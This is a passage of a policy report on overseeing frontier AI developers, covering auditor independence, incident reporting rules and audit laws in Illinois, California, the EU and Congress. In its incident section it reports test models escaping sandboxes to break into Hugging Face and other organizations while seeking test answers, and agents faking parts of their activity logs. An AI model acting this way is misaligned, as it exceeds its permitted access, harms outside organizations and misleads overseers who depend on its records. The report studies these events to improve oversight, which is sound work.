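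A large firm that audits AI developers alongside hundreds of other clients could still have a conflict of interest if the partner who signs the reports earns her bonus from a single developer.

Auditors can also fail by accepting weak evidence, as the case of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. For several years, EY reportedly relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the bank in Singapore directly. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by accepting the developer's own computing records instead of asking the company that rented out the chips.

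Germany's supervisors did badly too. In 2019 the financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on suspicious accounts at Wirecard. The head of the audit regulator lost his job after he admitted trading Wirecard shares while his office was looking into EY's work. The audit regulator eventually fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

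### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new airliner before passengers can fly on it, but it has too few engineers to check every part. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees inspect designs and approve them on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, and from 2009 it also chose and managed most of them.

The 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, originally based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The company also persuaded the agency to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

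A congressional investigation later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees who responded reported undue pressure in their certification work. These employees had little independence, because Boeing selected them, paid them and controlled their careers. The FAA could legally refuse approval, but it relied on outdated information. In 2020 Congress required the agency to approve these employees individually and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

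AI regulators with few experts may be tempted to delegate in the same way. Delegating would be more dangerous if a developer could change its filters weekly and choose which changes to mention.

### What Congress changed after Enron

Before 2002, American accountants largely supervised themselves, and firms reviewed each other's work. That year the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that supervises the auditors of listed companies under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission. It registers audit firms, writes standards, inspects a sample of their audits and can fine or ban firms. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. Its budget comes mainly from a fee on listed companies in general, so no single company or audit firm can punish it by withholding money.

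The act also dealt with several of the problems at Enron. An auditor can no longer sell bookkeeping and many other services to a company it audits. The partner in charge of the audit must hand over to someone else after five years. If a company hires a chief executive or senior finance officer who worked on its audit within the past year, the audit firm can't audit it. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is under review, has to hire the auditor and set the fee.

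However, the company still pays the auditor, and its directors still choose the firm. Those directors represent the shareholders, who usually want accurate accounts because false ones could cost them money. An AI audit would also have to protect people who own no shares in the developer and who might want to know about a danger that shareholders would prefer to keep quiet. The law also did nothing to increase the number of large audit firms, which had fallen from five to four when Andersen collapsed. In 2011 the oversight board considered making companies change firms regularly, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition.

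The board's inspectors still find poor work. In 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, and a company's accounts can be accurate even when the audit was poor, but the failure rate is high after two decades of supervision. The supervisor can also lose its independence. KPMG hired several of the board's employees, and some of them helped it find out which of its audits the inspectors were about to review. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

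Politicians can weaken a supervisor too. In May 2025 the House voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, in the same budget bill that would have suspended state AI laws. The Senate dropped the proposal.

### Five remedies

The best evidence for changing who pays comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In a 2013 study that Stein and colleagues cite, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly divided several hundred of these factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

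The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they checked then cut their pollution. The result is strong, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the repeat measurements. It is also much easier to measure chimney smoke a second time than to recheck a judgment that an AI model is unlikely to help a terrorist.

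| Remedy | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees: all developers pay into a fund, which pays the auditors | A developer cutting off a critical auditor's income | Developers could still pick lenient auditors or restrict access |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a favorable auditor | The regulator might choose badly or for political reasons |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors checking their old colleagues, or going easy on a future employer | A small supply of experts gets smaller |
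| Licensing | Unqualified or dishonest auditors selling their services | Weak standards could give bad auditors official credibility, and strict ones could keep out newcomers |
| An auditor of auditors | Poor work that nobody else would notice | It needs expertise, access to the same secrets, and independence of its own |

Pooled fees and independent assignment of auditors work best together. If a fund paid the auditor but the developer chose her, she would still have a reason to please the developer. She would also need a legal right to see the evidence, because neither reform would help much if the developer could withhold it. Both reforms would also face opposition. After credit rating agencies paid by issuers gave high ratings to bad mortgage debt, the Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to some of the securities they rated. The final law largely reduced this to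 a study, and regulators never set up the system.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving in either direction between developers and auditors to observe cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods would make recruitment harder for a new profession whose most qualified recruits often come from the companies it audits. A narrower rule that barred people only from auditing their former employer would let someone who had just left OpenAI audit Google immediately, though she might be too harsh on a former rival.

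### Public or private auditors

In the nine auditing systems that Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies were more involved where outsiders could suffer serious harm and where a few companies dominated the market. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. A government agency and a private firm can still share one audit, for example if the firm collects the evidence and the agency judges it.

Stein and colleagues would leave the most sensitive model tests to public bodies, but private firms could examine a developer's management and security, as auditors already do in other industries. A regulator could appoint these firms from a pool according to their expertise. Even with this help, a public body in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. Taxes and industry fees would pay for it.

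The study is better evidence of what governments do than of what works, because it assumes that an audit system is effective when the auditors' characteristics suit the risks. Public bodies are heavily involved in aviation, yet the FAA relied on Boeing's employees when it approved the 737 MAX.

A public auditor doesn't depend on developers for repeat business, can handle classified information, and can be given the legal power to demand records. But governments struggle to match developers' salaries, and they can have conflicts of interest even if they take no money from developers. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors it regulated, and an American government that wants to win a race with China might not want an auditor to find that a leading model is unsafe.

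Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors, both nonprofit and commercial, because they don't want safety to depend entirely on the government's expertise and speed. They would put a body like the PCAOB above these auditors, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Brundage thinks this body could pay more than a government agency and still fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Both proposals allow private firms to do much of the work under public supervision. They differ mainly on who should examine the inside of a model, where mistakes and leaks could do the most harm. Public auditors seem the safer choice for that work if they can hire enough experts, though there is little evidence for this.

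### The first state laws on AI auditors

In 2026 Virginia and California passed laws on who may check AI systems. None of the three requires a developer to hire anyone.

| | Virginia: HB 797 | California: SB 813 | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in April 2026 | Signed on September 9, 2026 | Signed on September 9, 2026 |
| What it sets up | A study of whether to create a system of verification organizations | A voluntary state designation for verification organizations | A compulsory register for auditors who check compliance with state law |
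| Deadline | Report due by November 1, 2026 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Register due by January 1, 2029 |
| Can the audited company pay? | Not covered | Yes, at market rates, whatever the result | Yes, if the fee is reasonable |

Virginia's bill would originally have let verification organizations apply to a state agency for a license, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). The final text, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), only requires a legislative commission to study the idea, including whether anyone can measure AI risks well enough. Fathom (2026) still called the law a landmark and reported votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0.

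An early version of California's SB 813 would have protected companies from lawsuits over harm caused by an AI model if a private organization had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have given companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The final law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets a court consider an audit but doesn't require the court to treat it as decisive. This is safer for victims, but it gives companies less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

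A designated organization must be free of the audited company's control and must report each year any changes in its funding. The state must set up procedures for suspending organizations, taking into account conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses. Security is a concern even for careful evaluators such as METR, which had two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also rely on verification organizations.

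AB 1405 has more detailed rules. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of companies' compliance with California's AI laws must register first. A voluntary study of a model's abilities probably wouldn't count as such an audit. Auditors can't review their own work or seek a job with the company during the audit, and for 12 months they can't assign someone to audit work she was responsible for as the company's employee. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators removed that ban, so auditors can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

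According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the law, arguing that it was premature because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors. The final law partly allows for this problem by requiring auditors to follow widely recognized standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The state will publish each auditor's description of its methods and qualifications, with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

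The audit report must state its limitations and any important gaps in the evidence, but the auditor gives it to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The state can investigate a complaint, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Unlike the PCAOB, the state has no duty to inspect audits regularly, so a poor audit could go unnoticed unless an employee or someone else who had seen the work complained.

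## Reporting of accidents and near misses

Even a good audit can't detect problems that arise after it ends. Reactor operators and drug companies must report serious problems by set deadlines. AI developers disclosed several serious problems in the summer of 2026, almost entirely by choice, so those cases are the best test so far of voluntary reporting.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. A hazard is a condition that could lead to either. Suppose a developer tests a model's hacking skills on computers that staff wrongly believe are sealed off from the internet. The open connection is a hazard. If the model finds a real company's website and stops there, that is a near miss, but if it breaks in, that is an incident. Near misses are usually more common than incidents and often have the same causes,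 so a company that learns about them can fix a weakness before it leads to harm.

A reporting system needs a threshold for what must be reported, or companies will decide for themselves what is serious, and cautious ones may send the regulator too many trivial reports. It also needs a deadline, because a company could otherwise wait until it had finished its own investigation or launched its next product. The rules must define when the reporting period starts, which could be at the event itself, the first suspicion or a confirmed finding. The report has to go to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator, the victims or other companies with the same weakness. The person who reports needs protection, since the people who know most about a mistake often made it themselves or work for the company that did.

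### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the models' hacking skills, with their usual refusals reduced, when the models left the test environment and searched for the test's answers. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI said its security team had also discovered the activity internally.

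That first account mentioned no earlier warnings. Five weeks later, OpenAI's longer *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) revealed that an internal team had seen signs of trouble in late May, when agents were using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed some weaknesses and let the tests resume, but the leaders in charge of that response didn't know about the message board. Only an alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation.

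OpenAI had software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI told the public, Hugging Face and the maker of the flawed software about the incident. It is less clear whether the company told any government. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a September 2 letter to OpenAI that its reply to his earlier questions named no law enforcement body or government agency that it had informed. That doesn't prove that OpenAI informed none, but a reporting law would have specified whom it had to tell.

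METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the models' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they examined only the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. They therefore could not establish who at OpenAI had known what in May, or why the warning had gone no further.

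### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On July 23 Anthropic began searching 141,006 runs of its hacking tests, and by the next day it had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

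Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the three organizations on July 27, and published its account on July 30. The two organizations it could reach at first had not noticed anything. As with OpenAI, it is unclear whether any government heard before the public did. Casar (2026) wrote that Anthropic had not answered his question about this.

The search also missed a fourth break-in, from January. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that it had wrongly assumed had no internet access. One of those tests contained the break-in, which Anthropic disclosed on September 9, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

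In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that its own claims about what they believed had been too strong. First reports often contain mistakes like this, which is why nuclear regulators want a quick notice followed by a fuller written account.

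Both companies disclosed what had happened soon after they understood it, OpenAI in one day and Anthropic in six, but they took much longer to find out. OpenAI's agents first gained unauthorized internet access on May 26, eight weeks before the public announcement. Anthropic didn't notice the April case for about three months or the January case for about seven. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had usually checked only a sample of its test records, and only after the tests.

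The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that a company that causes harm may hold the only records that explain it, and may never look at them unless something outside the company prompts it to. Anthropic's search is a good example.

These examples may make voluntary reporting look better than it is, because we know only about problems that someone disclosed or discovered. Meta disclosed similar cases, and the UK AI Security Institute reported one from its own tests of Claude. But Mission Local describes a Reuters investigation that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

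### What a legal duty would have changed

California's SB 53 was already in force, but according to the state, it did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the event "did not meet the threshold".

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

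- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, which in practice means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

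The first three clearly don't fit, since nobody was hurt and nobody has suggested damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth is harder to dismiss. It excludes deception during a test designed to produce that deception, but OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. On August 26, more than two weeks after the state official spoke, METR published its finding that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI could reply that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the law includes no method for measuring that.

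The California State Assembly's briefing for the same hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarized the duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, but left out deception.

The clause on deception would probably not have covered Anthropic's cases, because the company found no attempt by Claude to hide what it had done.

New York's amended RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions, so it would probably have missed these cases too, even if it had been in force. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had similar wording. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered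 the Hugging Face break-in. Its wording makes this plausible, though OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had grown.

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Such incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

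That category fits a break-in better than anything in SB 53. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, and Anthropic's cases occurred in tests it regularly runs before release. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for its incident, although GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, was also involved. The European rules might therefore have applied to some of these events, but a company would have had good arguments that they did not.

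If the events had qualified everywhere, and the clock had started when each company identified its own models' role, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | OpenAI, from July 20 | Anthropic's first three cases, from July 24 |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois: 72 hours | July 23 | July 27 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach: five days | July 25 | July 29 |
| California: 15 days | August 4 | August 8 |
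| What the companies did | Told the public on July 21 | Contacted the victims on July 27 and told the public on July 30 |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, but nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that it was. A duty to report after discovery would have required the companies to tell the government too, and might have led Anthropic to report a few days sooner, but it would not have helped either company discover the problem.

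A duty to report near misses might have made more difference. If OpenAI had been required to report unauthorized internet access within 15 days of an employee noticing it, a report on the events of late May would have been due around June 10, a month before the models broke into Hugging Face. Writing the report would also have forced the team that saw the activity to tell someone responsible for dealing with it. But the rule would have worked only if team members recognized that what they had seen was reportable, and OpenAI's account suggests that people did not grasp its importance.

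Who receives a report also matters. Under SB 53, the emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public can't request them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but Johnson (2025), a reporter for CalMatters, notes that it will be anonymous, so readers won't know which models were involved. If OpenAI had told only the state, Anthropic might not have heard in time to begin its search in July.

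*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law. In November the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that weak safeguards had led to the break-in, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (LAist, 2026). The law didn't require anyone to report the break-in, even though the state considered it serious enough to sue over.

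### Protection for employees who speak up

If a company knows about a danger and says nothing, an employee may be the only person who can tell outsiders. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms in May 2024, the company dropped them. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns with regulators and the public.

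SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, and from making rules that prevent such reports. For protection to apply, the employee must reasonably believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell directors about the reports every quarter.

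SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said a major reason was a memo he had sent the board about poor security. OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information and that his concerns played no part. Under SB 53, an employee in this position would have to show that a protected report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

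But these protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this restriction to late amendments. An engineer who maintains the test computers might notice before any safety specialist that a model has reached the internet, yet the law might not protect her. The law also doesn't cover outside contractors, and a contractor built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases.

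An older California law protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a crime, which could include breaking into another company's computers. Either statute would be less likely to cover a report of a near miss that broke no law. The European Union's protections for people who report violations of the AI Act took effect in August 2026 and also cover contractors, but they too depend on a violation.

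Stronger whistleblower protection would probably not have changed much in the summer of 2026. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about its cases, so nobody could have reported them. Some people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs, but the company says these were not passed on to more senior staff, and there is no public evidence that anyone kept quiet out of fear. Protection would matter more when managers understand a danger and decide to hide it.

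### The risk that companies will stop looking

Reporting laws could also make things worse, because a duty that begins when a company discovers an incident gives the company a reason not to look for one. Anthropic searched its records voluntarily, and its findings led to critical press coverage and demands from Congress. OpenAI published a detailed report in August, and the state sued it in November. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it's safer to keep fewer records and search them less often.

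A regulator that treats the number of reports as a measure of danger can penalize the more careful company. Suppose two developers each have 20 near misses in a year. One checks all its records and reports 20, while the other checks a random tenth and reports about two. The regulator would judge the first company more dangerous because it checked more thoroughly.

Aviation once faced a similar problem. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

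The next year, the FAA set up a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened, and NASA's analysts may ask for more detail. They then remove identifying information, warn anyone who needs to act, and add many of the reports to a public database. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

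Aviation combines compulsory reporting of accidents with confidential reporting of lesser mistakes. Airlines must notify accident investigators immediately of crashes and certain serious incidents. A pilot who reports her own mistake within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it some other way. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot loses it if the FAA has found her in violation within the previous five years.

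A similar arrangement for AI would give companies more incentive to report. In a hypothetical case, reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and there is a 10% chance that someone would expose it anyway. A company that cared only about money would report the incident only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $45 million. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, a penalty above $4.5 million would be enough. The actual maximum fine under SB 53 is lower than either figure, at $1 million per violation.

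Some features of the aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that many readers could guess which one had written a report. Flight recorders, radar and air traffic controllers also provide evidence that an airline can't easily hide, whereas an AI developer may have the only record of what its model did. A confidential system for AI would therefore need rules about which records developers must keep and how often they must check them, so that a company could not avoid its duty to report by failing to look for incidents.

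## Laws and proposals for compulsory audits and approval before release

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model helps novices with harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for making a pathogen. Novices with the model succeed three times as often as those with only the internet. The developer's safety framework promised stronger safeguards before release if a model at least doubled novices' success rate, but the developer releases this one with its usual safeguards.

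In this invented case, a law could require the company to hire an auditor to check whether it had kept its promise. It could also have an outsider judge whether the danger is acceptable, whatever the company had promised, or let an official stop the release. People often call all three "oversight", but a law can include one without the others. A company whose own rules are lax can pass a compliance audit and still sell a dangerous model, and an outside expert who thinks the model is too dangerous may have no power to stop its release.

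Powers to stop a model also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Where approval is required before release, as with medicines, the company must convince an authority before it can sell the product, whereas under an emergency power it can sell the product until an authority finds a reason to intervene.

### The Illinois audit duty

Illinois is the first American state to require frontier developers to hire outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

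The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to hire an auditor every year if its model was trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. A lab that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would be exempt, however capable its model.

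The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority.

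In the biology example, the auditor should report that the company broke its promise. But the law requires the framework only to describe how the company sets its danger thresholds. If the company had promised to act only when a model quadrupled novices' success, it would have kept that promise, and the auditor would have no legal basis for failing it. Illinois therefore requires a compliance audit but no outside judgment of whether the risk is acceptable.

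The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can make her read them on its premises, restrict her notes and forbid copying. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or use of the model, though an auditor could argue that she needs both. An audit based only on documents would fall short of AAL-1, the lowest assurance level, which includes private tests of the model.

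Neither the company nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, who doesn't need a license.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. As in California, it may remove sensitive details if it explains the cuts. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have given that state's attorney general this right, according to LegiPlex. Illinois officials therefore have no routine way to check whether the company cut too much from a report on its own conduct. But the company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it offers a frontier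 model plus five years, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the company's own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales.

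A bad audit doesn't automatically lead to a fine, but it would give the attorney general evidence of a kind California's attorney general has to find some other way. Cooley, another law firm, warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises them to review how legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies to the audit. Cooley's warning suggests the audits could have real consequences, but it may also lead companies to put fewer doubts in writing.

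The Illinois law does not let any official stop a model because it is dangerous. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an audit, and neither do California's new laws on AI auditors.

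### External tests and powers to intervene in Europe

The European Union relies more on testing the models themselves. Under the safety chapter of its code of practice, developers of the most powerful models promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test each model for severe risks, in addition to their own tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show another way that it complies with the AI Act.

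The promise has two exceptions. A company can skip the external test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. The second exception is realistic because few organizations can do this work, but a company might also fail to find evaluators because it offered poor terms.

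The company, not the external evaluators, decides whether the model is safe enough. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in advance and promises not to proceed if the model fails them. It normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the day of release, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply.

The European Commission can intervene after a model is released, although the EU doesn't require approval beforehand. The Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model's code if necessary. It can then tell the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a company that refuses.

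OpenAI will also have to pay for a yearly independent audit of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act. That audit will cover matters such as illegal content and harm to children and elections, so it probably won't include much about pathogens.

Some laws require checks before release for particular uses of AI rather than for the most capable models. Cooley cites Vietnam, where high-risk systems must undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes. Such a rule can work well for a system with one purpose, such as reading X-rays. It is harder to apply to a general model, because its most dangerous use may be one its developer didn't intend.

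### What the federal government can require now

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call. The order doesn't require compliance audits or give the government power to reject a model.

The same month, the government nevertheless issued the directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could evidently get a model withdrawn without a standing law on the subject. But there were no published criteria that the public could use to judge the decision, or that other developers could follow to avoid a similar directive.

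### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and undergo audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by CAISI, the federal testing center, would have conducted the audits. The draft also covered other subjects, such as jobs and fraud.

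In return, the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called this a "non-starter". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan turned the part about frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

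The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains all three elements: a compliance audit, an outside judgment of the risk, and a power to stop a model. They apply to different groups of developers, all of which must have trained a frontier model:

| Who | Size over the previous three years | Main duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model |
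| Large developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A yearly compliance audit |
| Very large developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The yearly audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

The spending test would cover some companies that Illinois misses, such as a lab with $60 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion. But a developer with no revenue would still avoid both the audit and the IVO.

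The federal compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, with two useful differences. Auditors would have a right of access to "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, which should settle whether they can interview staff. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, a company could no longer pass an audit by following a framework that promised almost nothing.

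### How an outsider would judge acceptable risk

For the largest developers, an IVO would have to judge whether the company's safeguards, management and monitoring keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. The bill counts a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, taking into account the probability and size of both. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do and *B* the expected benefit, the test is roughly:

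*p* × *H* < *B*

Suppose a model is likely to bring $200 billion in benefits, and the feared catastrophe would do $10 trillion in harm. The model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2%. An IVO that estimated the probability at 1% would approve of the company's safeguards, and one that estimated it at 3% would not. Nobody can currently measure such a risk precisely enough to tell which estimate is right.

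The test also sets no upper limit on risk, so a sufficiently useful model could pass with a risk that would alarm most people. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, compare a reactor's estimated risk of core damage with a fixed benchmark. The bill doesn't account for who would benefit, although customers and shareholders might get most of the benefits while strangers bore much of the risk.

An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information made an earlier favorable finding wrong, it would have to report that within seven days. The government could order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted report, which Illinois officials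 have no explicit right to do. The assessments would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

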